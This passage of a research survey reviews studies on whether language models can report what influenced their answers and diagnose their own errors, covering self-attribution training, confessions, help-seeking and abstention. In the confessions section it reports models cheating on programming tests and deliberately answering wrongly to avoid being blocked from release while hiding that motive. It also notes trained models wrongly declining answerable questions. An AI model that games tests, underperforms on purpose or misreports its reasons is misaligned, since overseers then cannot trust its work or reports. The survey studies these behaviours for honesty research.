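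In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) traced how information flowed through Llama-3-8B when it answered questions based on documents. They examined 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each of three question sets. In right answers, information passed through longer chains of intermediate steps and spread over more tokens than in wrong answers, where a few tokens dominated. The comparison is between right and wrong answers, so it does not show whether a model that answered wrongly lacked evidence or used it poorly.

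### Do models have privileged access?

If a model's activations contain information about its errors, the model might be able to report things about itself that no outsider could work out. Philosophers call this privileged access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, presents it as the hypothesis that, with suitable prompting or training, a model can draw on internal states that an outsider cannot reliably infer from its behaviour.

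Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found evidence for it. They had 18 models make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. A second model, the predictor, then had to guess what the first would answer in a similar case that differed in at most two details. The value of an explanation is the share of the predictor's errors that it removes:

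gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 25%. Gains ranged from 11% to 36.5% across the 18 models.

A good explanation might help no matter which model wrote it, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more useful in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements.

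The advantage is consistent but small. Explanations from outsiders delivered 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the explanations' value did not depend on special access to how the model reached a particular answer. The rest might not depend on it either. A model that gives great weight to age when it judges patients will probably also mention age when it explains a judgement, because the same training shaped both. Its explanation would then predict its behaviour better than an outsider's, even if it had no such access.

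Some explanations were also misleading. In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

Some of the evidence against privileged access comes from a 2026 study by Song and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues summarise. Models predicted their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, no better than they predicted that of other models. This suggests that they inferred it from the text, as an outsider would. However, a separate program applies the temperature after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network has no direct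 record of it. The result shows that apparent self-knowledge can be ordinary inference, but it is weaker evidence about information that the activations do contain.

Barez and colleagues cite further evidence for and against privileged access. Models can sometimes detect when researchers insert a concept into their activations, and a model trained to interpret another model's activations usually does better if it starts as a copy of that model. But tools that read activations did not help AI agents predict a model's behaviour any better than transcripts alone. They conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

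The cached trace that Afendulev and colleagues found is a plausible basis for privileged access, since someone who sees only the transcript does not have it. But another copy of the same model would build practically the same cache by reading the same transcript, so the advantage would come from being the same model, not from remembering having answered.

None of these experiments tests whether a model can identify the causes of its own errors better than an outsider can, and neither the source reports nor the heart-disease judgements required the model to recognise that it had made an error. A fair comparison would use errors whose cause the transcript does not reveal, such as those made when a false document agrees with a false memory. It would also need to label each error's cause using experiments that change each source. Tests of eleven frontier models with the CREDIT method come closer,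 because they concern what an answer depended on.

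## Training models to report what their answers depended on

A user who suggests an answer and gets the same one back cannot tell whether the model agreed independently or just followed the suggestion. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) developed CREDIT, a method that trains a model to report which happened. The model should name a piece of information if and only if its answer depended on it. They call this ability self-attribution. It is a narrower task than diagnosing an error, because the answer may be right. But blaming a false document for a wrong answer requires first establishing that the answer depended on the document.

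### When a suggestion counts as influential

CREDIT gets its labels from removal tests. A model receives a question along with a piece of information that points to an answer s, and it gives an answer a. It then answers the same question four times without that information. Let c be the number of those four answers that match s. The information is

influential, if a = s and c ≤ 1;

non-influential, if a ≠ s or c ≥ 3;

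unscored, if a = s and c = 2.

In one case, the user asked which character Patrick Duffy played in the television series *Dallas* and suggested J.R. Ewing. Qwen3-8B gave that answer. Without the suggestion, it gave the correct answer, Bobby Ewing, all four times, so c = 0 and the suggestion was influential. In another case, the user suggested that a game of Monopoly has 32 houses. The model agreed, but it also answered 32 all four times without the suggestion, so c = 4 and the suggestion was non-influential. If only two of the four answers had been 32, Zhou and colleagues would have left the case unscored, because the model's own answer would have been too unstable to tell whether the suggestion had influenced it.

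The rule does not depend on whether the information is true. It also misses some effects. If a wrong suggestion leads the model to give an answer that is neither its original one nor the suggested one, the suggestion counts as non-influential, even though it changed the answer.

A language-model judge decides whether two answers match, and its decisions sometimes produce doubtful labels. When a user suggested that "raindrops" keep falling in the Burt Bacharach song, the model's own answers were "raindrops" once and "rain" three times. The judge counted only the first as a match, so the suggestion was labeled influential. Human annotators questioned 8 of 100 labels, but the overall rate is probably lower because all 100 came from cases where the trained model's report disagreed with the label.

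### Frontier models without training

Zhou and colleagues tested eleven frontier models on 1,708 questions, each asked once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one. The researchers prompted each model to end with a line naming any supplied information its answer depended on, or "none" if it had answered from its own knowledge. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50, the same as guessing, to 0.66.

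When the suggestion had changed their answer, nine of the models credited it in only 1% to 31% of cases, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 10% and GPT-6.1-sol at 17%. The other two credited suggestions more often, including ones that had not changed their answers. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of influential suggestions and 65% of non-influential ones, and GPT-5.5 credited 55% and 23%.

GPT-5.5 had the best score, but suggestions rarely changed its answers, so by these figures only about one in six of its attributions was correct.

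### The four steps of CREDIT

1. The model answers questions that come with a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a tool's output or another AI's answer. It writes its reasoning, an answer and a final line stating what it relied on.
2. It answers each question four more times without the information, and the influence rule turns the results into a label. Zhou and colleagues discard the unscored cases.
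3. A program keeps the reasoning and the answer but replaces the final line. If the information was influential, the new line names it and adds "I would not have given this answer without it". Otherwise the line reads "RELIED ON: none".
4. The model trains on these edited responses, with at most about two non-influential examples for each influential one. Qwen3-8B trained on about 27,500 examples.

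On a test of 105 trivia questions with user suggestions, Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86 after training. Two more training runs reached 0.87 and 0.90. Three other open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, scored between 0.60 and 0.80 before training and between 0.85 and 0.90 after. On the 1,708 questions given to the frontier models, all four trained models scored 0.79 to 0.81. This comparison is uneven because the frontier models were only given an instruction, not trained for the task.

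CREDIT makes the influence of a suggestion visible but does not reduce it. The training hardly changed what Qwen3-8B answered. When the prompt contained a wrong suggestion, the model was right 59% of the time before training and 57% after.

Several comparisons help show what produced the gain. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the final lines among the training examples, so that the model learned the format but not the correct labels, it scored 0.50. The untrained model scored 0.51 when instructed to name information only if the answer would change without it, and 0.56 with a stricter wording.

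Zhou and colleagues also tried putting the acknowledgment in the model's reasoning, following an earlier method called verbalization fine-tuning. They added a sentence to each influential example in which the model admits that the suggestion is shaping its answer. The model learned to write such admissions, and its reasoning scored 0.74, but its final line still scored 0.50. The influence would therefore often be clear only to someone who read the reasoning. The original training examples often ended with an uncorrected "none", which might have taught the model to end its own answers that way, so they repeated the training without scoring the final line. The result was the same.

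CREDIT has a related problem because it corrects the final line but leaves the reasoning unchanged. When the trained model drafted a statement in its reasoning, the final line contradicted that draft in 26% of responses, compared with 2% before training.

### Agreement and dependence

A simple rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two agree does surprisingly well on this test, with a balanced accuracy of 0.76 to 0.89 depending on the model and the set of questions. When the suggestion was wrong, the rule scored 0.99 on Qwen3-8B's answers to the trivia test, compared with 0.88 for the trained model's own reports. A model seldom comes up with a particular wrong answer by itself, so if it gives the one the user suggested, it almost certainly got it from the user.

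The rule works poorly when the suggestion is correct, because the model may already have known the answer. In these cases the rule scored 0.58 and the trained model scored 0.83. Among all answers that agree with the suggestion, the rule can only score 0.50, because it attributes every one of them to the suggestion. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score on these answers from 0.49 to 0.77.

This result is less impressive for diagnosing errors than it looks from the headline figures, because the trained reports add most when the answer is right. When an answer is known to be wrong and to match the user's suggestion, the match alone is nearly always enough to identify the suggestion as the cause.

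A classifier given only the question and the suggested answer could predict the suggestion's influence with an AUC of 0.78, presumably because some questions are harder than others. Adding the model's report raised the AUC to 0.87, so the reports contain information that an outsider could not easily work out. Zhou and colleagues claim only that the reports are fairly accurate, not that the model is introspecting.

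Across six types of information, about one in six of the trained Qwen3-8B's reports were wrong. In the *Dallas* example, it adopted the answer J.R. Ewing but reported that it had relied on nothing. In the Monopoly example, it wrongly reported that it would not have answered 32 without the suggestion. Of the 142 false attributions, 139 were on answers that agreed with the information, so the model was still treating agreement as dependence. It wrongly credited the information more often when its own answer was unstable, 40% of the time when only three of its four answers without the information had matched, compared with 16% when all four had.

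Rerunning the model without the suggestion would be more accurate than a trained report. One extra answer reproduced the labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, although this figure is somewhat inflated because that answer was one of the four used to determine the label. The advantage of a trained report is that it comes with the answer and needs no extra runs.

### New kinds of information

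If CREDIT taught the model to recognise dependence in general, its reports should also be accurate for information in an unfamiliar form. The table shows Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy before training, after training on user suggestions alone, and after training on all four types.

| How the information arrived | Untrained | Suggestions only | Four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
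| Tool output | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Question metadata (not in training) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| User claiming expertise (not in training) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Note in the system prompt (not in training) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Training on suggestions alone made the model worse at reporting when its answers depended on tools. It learned that the final line should name either the user's suggestion or nothing, so it reported "none" in 63 of 75 validation cases where a tool's output had changed the answer. A company that trained its assistant this way would get better reports of when customers' claims influenced an answer, but worse reports of when its own search results did.

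The transfer to metadata is weaker than the gain of 0.24 suggests. The metadata in this test was a tag reading "verified-answer" in front of the question, and the untrained model often copied the tag into its final line. If copying counts as an attribution, the gain falls to 0.13. With a differently worded tag, the gain was only 0.04.

CREDIT also worked on longer passages from a separate benchmark, FaithEval, where each passage is written to support a wrong answer to a science question. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. Before training, it had credited almost every passage with affecting its answer, including 65% of those that made no difference.

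The trained Qwen3-8B usually failed to credit notes in the system prompt, the text a developer writes to set up a model before the user writes anything. One note began "Answer key for this session", which a model might treat as confidential, but a neutral note stating the answer was credited no more often. The model followed the neutral note almost every time, even when the note was wrong, and credited it in 2% of the cases where it had changed the answer. Mentioning system prompts in the instruction made little difference. Zhou and colleagues did not train the model on such notes, so they cannot tell whether it lacked practice or has a stronger tendency to leave them out. Developers often put a company's rules in the system prompt, and an outdated rule there could mislead customers without appearing in any report.

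Reports were also less accurate when two pieces of information contradicted each other. With one correct and one wrong piece in the prompt, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.75, up from 0.64. When its answer had depended on another AI's statement, it reported this in only 8% to 9% of cases.

### Rewarding accurate explanations

CREDIT shows the model examples of correct reports. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) instead used reinforcement learning, and tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. With this method, the model writes its own explanations, and training makes those that earn a reward more likely.

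In one of their illustrations, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to choose whether Jordan's motive was to be helpful or to take credit. The model chooses being helpful. The researchers then add the word "secretly" to the description of Jordan staying late, and suppose that the model now chooses taking credit. An accurate explanation of the second choice should mention the secrecy, but it should leave the secrecy out if the added word had not changed the model's choice.

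Let I equal 1 if the insertion changed the model's decision and 0 if it did not. Let M equal 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 otherwise. The reward for each explanation is

r = 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise.

Half of the insertions in the data changed the decision, so a model that always or never mentioned the insertion would earn half the possible reward. The final score is the correlation between I and M, which is 0 in either case and 1 for perfect reports.

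For random inserted words, the correlation rose to 0.54 in Llama and 0.40 in Qwen. For hints about what someone, such as the user's teacher, believes the answer is, Cheah and colleagues report correlations of 0.66 and 0.61, respectively. Before training, the models hardly ever mentioned such hints.

They also trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models learned this about equally well, but when asked for an explanation, they still left out the influences they could detect. Zhou and colleagues found something similar when they trained acknowledgments into the reasoning. In both cases, the model learned to acknowledge an influence in one place but not in another. The two methods are harder to compare on hints because the paper prints the same pair of scores for both, which may be a copying mistake.

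Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was poor. After training on random words, Llama scored 0.18 on hints, and Qwen showed no transfer. Neither model transferred from hints to random words.

Zhou and colleagues tried a version of this reward on Qwen3-8B, and the model's balanced accuracy stayed at 0.51. They had not balanced their data, and the suggestions had no influence in about 79% of cases, so a model could earn most of the reward by always reporting "none". The model also got better at answering correctly despite the suggestions, which made "none" the right report more often. Because they left out balancing and other parts of the original method, they draw no conclusion about how well that method works.

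Cheah and colleagues took their influence labels from the model before training. Training may have changed the model's decisions, so a report that matched an old label could be false for the trained model. Some of the improvement may also have come from the decisions moving toward the labels. The paper is inconsistent about whether its final scores use the trained model's decisions or the original model's.

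### Explanations of a model that has changed

Whether old labels ruin the explanations is a question that Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested directly. Their main model was again Qwen3-8B. They gave it multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" and asked how its answer would change if the hint were removed. The training labels came from the original model's behavior. The full training objective was to minimise

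explanation error + λ × change in behavior,

where the second term measures how far the model's ordinary answers have moved from the original ones, and λ sets how heavily that counts.

Even with the second term, training changed the model's behavior somewhat. In some cases, an explanation could therefore match either the original model, which had supplied the labels, or the trained model. The explanations matched the trained model in 79% of these cases. The figure was 82% for a task about moral judgements and 63% for one about refusing requests. The explanations had evidently become linked to the model's current behavior, although the training never included labels for it. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling.

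Without the second term, the effect reversed, and the explanations described the original model better than the trained one. Guo and colleagues suggest that the labels must agree with the model's current behavior most of the time during training. When they added random errors to the labels, coupling appeared when agreement was at least 70%, but both kinds of accuracy collapsed at 60%.

That threshold does not seem to be general. In another experiment, they used labels from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which matched the labels from Qwen's own behavior on only 53% of examples. The explanations still fitted the trained Qwen better than they fitted either original model, though their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Perhaps another model's answers are less disruptive than random ones because they follow a consistent pattern. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a test of different learning rates also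 produced evidence against the agreement hypothesis.

The link carried over to behavior that the model acquired later. The researchers taught it answers to nonsense questions, without explanations, while training it to explain its answers to ordinary questions. The model then predicted with 90.5% accuracy how removing a hint would change its answers to the nonsense questions. A version that had never seen those questions did no better than chance. This suggests that a company that keeps retraining its assistant might not need new labels each time to keep the explanations accurate.

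The explanations may follow the behavior partly because the same computations produce both. When Guo and colleagues copied activations from one prompt into another, changes in the answer and changes in the explanation had a correlation of 0.89. Without the second training term, the correlation was 0.53.

If a model's explanations draw on its own computations, it should be easier to train a model to explain itself than to train another model to explain it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found this in three kinds of task. In the one closest to self-attribution, the trained model had to predict whether removing a hint would change Qwen3-8B's answer and, if so, what the new answer would be:

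| Model making the prediction | Both parts correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% |

The untrained Qwen3-8B predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although by design about half of the hints changed the answer.

This is some of the stronger evidence for privileged access, but it may have an ordinary explanation. A copy of Qwen3-8B can predict what Qwen3-8B would answer without the hint by working out its own answer to the question, whereas Llama has to learn which questions Qwen gets wrong, and how. Another task supports this reading. Llama-3.1-8B learned to describe patterns in its own activations no better than its close relative Llama-3-8B learned to describe them, and Qwen3-8B did worse than both. The advantage therefore seems to come from similarity to the model being explained. Li and colleagues also kept that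 model fixed, so a retrained copy was explaining the original rather than itself.

In both studies, the question identified the hint that might have mattered, so the model only had to predict the effect of removing it. A model diagnosing its own error would first have to find the likely cause among everything in its context.

### Confessions

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report its failures without telling it in advance where to look. After answering, the model writes a confession in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting a fault.

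In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. It reported in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might learn to be honest even if it can fool the scorer. If a real attempt at a programming task passes the tests 10% of the time and a cheat passes 50% of the time, cheating earns more reward. Denying the cheat afterwards might also fool the scorer half the time, but admitting it and pointing to the evidence should convince the scorer more often, so honesty is the easier way to earn the second reward. In a test with a deliberately weak scorer, the model learned to cheat on its answers, but its rate of confessing the failures rose to nearly 100%.

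Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and did not confess 4.4% of the time on average. As described, this rate would also be low for a model that seldom broke instructions, even if it rarely confessed when it did.

Most of the missed confessions occurred when the model was confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it had not detected its mistake. Barak and colleagues also note that the model was more likely to confess to deliberate misbehavior than to a failure caused by confusion. One would expect this from training for honesty, because it rewards a model for reporting what it can detect about its answer, and a confused model has not detected that anything went wrong.

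Missing, corrupted and misread information mostly cause errors of the second kind. The shop's assistant that read an altered refund policy could honestly state in its confession that it had followed the policy in full, and a scorer that saw the same altered page would have no reason to disagree. The assistant that mistakenly used the line about sale items would probably give the same confession, because it believed it had read the right line. Only the assistant that never received the policy and guessed has something to admit, and it can report the guess in the part of the confession meant for uncertainties.

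A model can also confess to an error but leave out the reason. In one test, the model was told that a score above 50% would prevent its release, which gave it a motive to answer wrongly on purpose. Training appeared to make the confessions worse in this test. Barak and colleagues found that in most of the apparent failures, the model admitted to wrong answers but did not say it had given them to avoid scoring above 50%.

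Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to a second model, which they used to detect whether a hint or bias had influenced the first model's answer. In many cases, the second model did worse with the confession than with the first model's written reasoning. The researchers were not surprised, since they had trained the first model to report wrongdoing in its confessions, and following a hint is not necessarily wrong.

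### From influence to error

Accurately reporting what influenced an answer is not enough to diagnose an error. Zhou and colleagues counted how often suggestions influenced the untrained Qwen3-8B on 500 new questions, leaving out 38 where the model's own answers were too mixed or could not be scored. The table totals the relevant cases and gives the report that a perfectly trained model would make in each.

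| What happened | Cases | Correct report |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer that depended on a correct suggestion | 93 | the suggestion |
| Wrong answer that depended on a false suggestion, when the model alone would have been right | 37 | the suggestion |
| Wrong answer that depended on a false suggestion, when the model alone would have been wrong too | 58 | the suggestion |
| Wrong answer despite a correct suggestion | 35 | none |
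| Wrong answer with a false suggestion that was not influential | 83 | none |

Of the 188 answers that depended on the suggestion, 95 (about half) were wrong, compared with 16% of the other 736. Dependence on the suggestion is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a particular answer is wrong.

If the model can trace its answer to the suggestion and is told the answer is wrong, it can infer that the suggestion was false, so the error came from corrupted information. But in 58 of those 95 cases, the model could not have answered correctly without the suggestion either. A complete diagnosis of those 58 errors would mention both the false suggestion and the missing fact, because the user also has to supply that fact.

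The other 118 wrong answers would all get the report "none", apart from any that the influence rule left unscored, so the report would not distinguish their causes. In 35, the user had supplied the correct answer and the model did not accept it, which is misread information. In most of the remaining 83, the model was also wrong without a suggestion, so it had either never stored the fact or failed to recall it.

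Working out why an answer was wrong from what influenced it is even harder with documents than with suggestions, because the model has to interpret a document, whereas a suggestion states an answer outright. In the shop example, the assistant could truthfully report "I relied on the refund policy" whether someone had altered the policy or the assistant had read the wrong line.

CREDIT's influence rule would give different results depending on how one divides the document. Taken separately, the line about sale items points to 14 days, and it would count as influential because the assistant that misread it would answer 30 if someone deleted it. The policy as a whole points to 30 days for a kettle. Since the assistant answered 14, the rule would label the policy non-influential, and the correct report would be "none". To call this a misreading, the model would have to recognise that it depended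 on a true statement about the wrong goods.

### Attempts to train the diagnosis itself

As of December 2026, no study seems to have trained one model to distinguish all three causes of its own errors, though several come close in some respects.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trains a model to explain its own behavior in a structured report. The report states how often the behavior occurs, which suspected causes experiments supported or ruled out, and what change to the input tested each one. In one example, the behavior is an error. The model explains code that multiplies a random fraction by a maximum, rounds down and adds a minimum. It works through every step correctly, but about 87% of the time it then states the wrong range for the result. However, the causes can be anything in the input, and the reports do not sort them into missing, corrupted and misread information.

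Two other studies do sort errors into categories, but neither has the model that made the error explain it. *Diagnosing Failures in Large Language Models' Answers* (2025) trains Qwen2.5-7B to label the main fault in a given answer, using a reference text for comparison. In *Programming with Data* (2026), an evaluator compares a wrong answer with the right one and labels the error a "conceptual gap" or a "reasoning deficit". A conceptual gap corresponds roughly to missing information and a reasoning deficit to misread information, though conceptual gaps also include confusion about things the model has learned. Neither category covers errors caused by a false document.

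*Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) asks a model which of three sources its uncertainty about a question comes from: missing documents, its own limited ability or a badly posed question. Models tended to attribute the uncertainty to the question and seldom to their own limited ability. Corrupted information is again absent, and it would be hard to add because a plausible false document can leave a model quite certain of its answer.

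An earlier method, Self-Report Fine-Tuning, trained models to admit factual mistakes in simple question answering. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that this training generalized to admitting hidden aims in adversarial tests. But the models did not learn to name the causes of their mistakes.

Making the training examples may be part of the difficulty. Researchers can create missing information by leaving out a fact that the model does not know, and corrupted information by changing a document. They cannot create misreadings as directly, because they do not control how the model reads a document. They would have to collect cases where the model was given a correct document and still made a mistake. If the examples of corrupted information all came from an editing program and the misreadings were all natural errors, the model might learn to recognise edited text instead of the cause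 of its mistake.

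## Training models to ask, decline or practise according to the cause

A model can act on a diagnosis without stating it. If the shop's assistant never received the refund policy, it could ask for the policy or decline to answer. If it keeps reading the wrong line, it could practise checking which goods a rule covers. Researchers have trained models to respond in each of these ways, and the responses are easier to score than an explanation. But a model can respond the same way after different diagnoses, or without making one.

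### When more reasoning does not help

A model should ask for help only when it can't solve a problem alone. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, measured this in eight small models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families. They stopped a model partway through its reasoning, had it continue eight times from that point, and computed

V = correct continuations / 8.

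If V is above 0, they call the state an execution bottleneck, meaning the model can reach the answer, but not reliably. If V is 0, they call it a knowledge bottleneck, meaning more reasoning will not reliably supply the information the model needs.

These terms correspond only loosely to misread and missing information. A knowledge bottleneck can come from a fact that the model never encoded, a fact that it encoded but can't recall, or corrupted information. The shop assistant that read an altered policy would answer "14 days" in all eight continuations, so V would be 0 even though the assistant had a document that contained an answer.

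Eight continuations can also miss a solution that the model finds only occasionally. Lee and colleagues drew 64 new continuations from each of 160 states. The first eight all failed in 76 states, but at least one later continuation succeeded in 28 of those. As in the closed-book tests, the label depends partly on the number of attempts.

To find out what helps at each bottleneck, the researchers inserted one of three texts into failed attempts:

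- a prompt to reconsider, such as "Wait, let me double-check."
- a relevant hint, written by the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro after it had solved the problem, that did not reveal the answer
- a hint written for a different problem

At knowledge bottlenecks, the relevant hint raised the success rate far more than the prompt to reconsider, which helped a little. The irrelevant hint had almost no effect. That comparison matters because these states were chosen for having no successes, so their success rate could not fall and any inserted text might seem to help.

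The experiment shows that the content of the hints mattered, but it does not show that the models lacked a fact. In mathematics, the hints mainly described which approach to take. A model that succeeds with such a hint may already have had all the necessary facts and reasoned badly from them, an error that would come from misread information.

Small models often wrote words such as "wait" and "hmm", but gained less from them than larger models did. They also made less use of relevant hints. A small model therefore has to learn how to use help as well as when to ask for it.

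### Rewarding cheap solutions

Lee and colleagues built a training method called FlyBy around this distinction:

1. They collected failed attempts by Qwen3-4B on 800 problems. At points where the model had expressed doubt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a short question about what was missing, and an external model answered it.
2. They kept a case only if Qwen3-4B failed in all four continuations without the reply and succeeded in at least three of four with it. This left 95 rescued failures.
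3. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 475 examples. Some showed whole rescues, some only the question or the use of the reply, and the rest were ordinary reasoning without help.
4. They continued with reinforcement learning, in which the model could put questions to three external models at different prices. The external models saw only the question, not the problem, and a filter rejected questions that copied too much of the problem.

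The reward for an attempt was

r = 1 − 0.1 × C if the final answer was correct, and 0 otherwise,

where C is the attempt's cost, scaled from 0 for the cheapest attempt at that problem to 1 for the most expensive. The cost includes the model's own computation as well as the price of outside help.

The researchers tested the result on 1,158 problems that Qwen3-4B had solved in at most 4 of 16 attempts. Their main measure, pass@8, is the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct.

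| Model | Pass@8 | Single attempt correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.2% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, told that it may ask for help | 24.4% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, asks once before reasoning | 34.1% | 14.0% |
| After fine-tuning on rescued failures | 36.4% | 11.0% |
| FlyBy-4B, after reinforcement learning | 46.0% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, without help | 41.6% | 22.0% |

FlyBy-4B beats the larger Qwen3-14B on pass@8 but not on single attempts, which matter more to a user who receives one answer. FlyBy-4B's gain does not seem to come from copying answers out of the replies. When Qwen3-4B had to answer without reasoning, giving it a reply along with the problem raised its accuracy only from 10.2% to 12.2%.

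The model is rewarded for solving problems efficiently, not for diagnosing its errors, so good diagnosis can only be inferred from the results. Asking may also increase the reward when no information is missing. Lee and colleagues give the example of looking up a theorem because deriving it would take more work.

One of their examples shows that a question can be useful even when the bottleneck is execution. The model was calculating the force of wind on an antenna and got an implausibly small result. It asked for the correct drag formula, learned that the relevant area was diameter times length, and fixed its calculation. Two of eight continuations had succeeded before the question, so by the definition based on V, the model could already reach the answer. After the question, all eight succeeded.

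The most direct evidence about FlyBy-4B's diagnosis comes from a test on 50 problems. Wherever the model chose to ask, the researchers gave one copy the reply and made another keep reasoning for up to 512 tokens. The reply raised the success rate by 5.3 percentage points on average, while the extra reasoning had essentially no effect. This suggests that the model asks where a little more thinking would not help. Showing that it chooses well would also require giving it help at points where it did not ask and finding a smaller gain.

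FlyBy also doesn't check the information it obtains. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an external model can give a false reply that misleads the rest of the reasoning. A model that correctly recognised that it was missing information would then end up with corrupted information.

### Declining to answer

If nobody can supply the missing information, the model should decline to answer and preferably say what it lacks. Suppose a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used this example to introduce a test with over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets.

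They grouped the questions by the reason a model should decline to answer: nobody knows the answer, the question rests on a false premise, the model's knowledge may be out of date, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a detail, or the user's intention is unclear. But they scored only whether a model declined, not whether it gave the right reason.

Training two of the models to reason made them worse at this. They declined 24% less often on average than without that training, even on mathematics and science. Model size made almost no difference. The 20 models tested, including GPT-4o and o1, are now old, but newer results suggest that the problem persists. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that open and closed models declined only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information,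 although they answered most solvable questions correctly.

### Recognising a gap and answering anyway

A model that answers an unanswerable question may have noticed that it is unanswerable. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, studied five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on flawed mathematics problems. In some failures the model invented an answer, and in others it kept reasoning until it ran out of tokens. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at several points and asked for an immediate answer. The models could correctly decline when interrupted in more than half of the cases where they had run out of tokens.

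Liu and colleagues also asked the interrupted models to explain why the question was unanswerable, and the models often could. This is weaker evidence that they had already noticed the flaw, because they might have found it only after learning from the request that there was one. Probes trained on the models' activations avoid this problem. By the end of the reasoning, most probes distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions more than 80% of the time.

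Gu and colleagues call the difference between noticing and acting the detection-to-abstention gap. They had a language model read each reasoning trace and judge whether it recognised that information was missing. They then measured

abstention at detection = (questions where the model noticed and declined) / (questions where it noticed).

Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking recognised that information was missing in 52.9% of the questions but declined to answer only 21.1%, which is 40% of the questions where it recognised the gap. Both failures matter, because the model missed the gap in nearly half of the questions and answered anyway in most of the rest.

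### Making the verdict come first

Gu and colleagues try to close the gap with a method called Judge-Then-Solve. The model first checks what the question provides and writes a verdict, "answerable" or "unanswerable". If the verdict is "unanswerable", it must stop reasoning and decline. The researchers fine-tuned two models on 1,091 examples in this format, then used reinforcement learning. The reward depends on the format, the agreement between the verdict and the final response, and the response itself. A small additional term favours shorter responses when the model wrongly answers an unanswerable question.

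| Model and training | Noticed the gap | Declined | Declined when it noticed | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% | 91.8% |
| Reinforcement learning without a verdict | 64.7% | 52.7% | 81.4% | 90.3% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
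| Reinforcement learning without a verdict | 69.4% | 63.6% | 91.7% | 96.1% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% | 93.4% |

The near-perfect figures for declining after noticing are largely due to the format, which prevents a model from writing "unanswerable" and then solving the problem. Noticing improved much less in Qwen3. Instructing it to check for missing information, without any training, brought its detection rate to 72.8%, almost the same as with Judge-Then-Solve. The paper gives two figures for Qwen3's detection rate after ordinary reinforcement learning, 69.4% in a table and 77.8% in the text. If the higher one is right, Qwen3 was slightly worse at noticing after Judge-Then-Solve than after ordinary reinforcement learning.

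After training, DeepSeek wrongly declined 7.6% of answerable questions and Qwen3 wrongly declined 5.3%, whereas neither had declined any before.

The reward also treats information missing from the question differently from information missing from the model. On an answerable question, a correct answer earns 1 point for the response, a wrong answer earns 0, and declining loses 1, so a model that lacks a necessary fact scores better by guessing than by declining. Judge-Then-Solve could teach the shop's assistant to ask a customer which item they bought, but it would discourage the assistant from admitting that it never learned a fact it was expected to know.

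### Learning from one unanswerable problem

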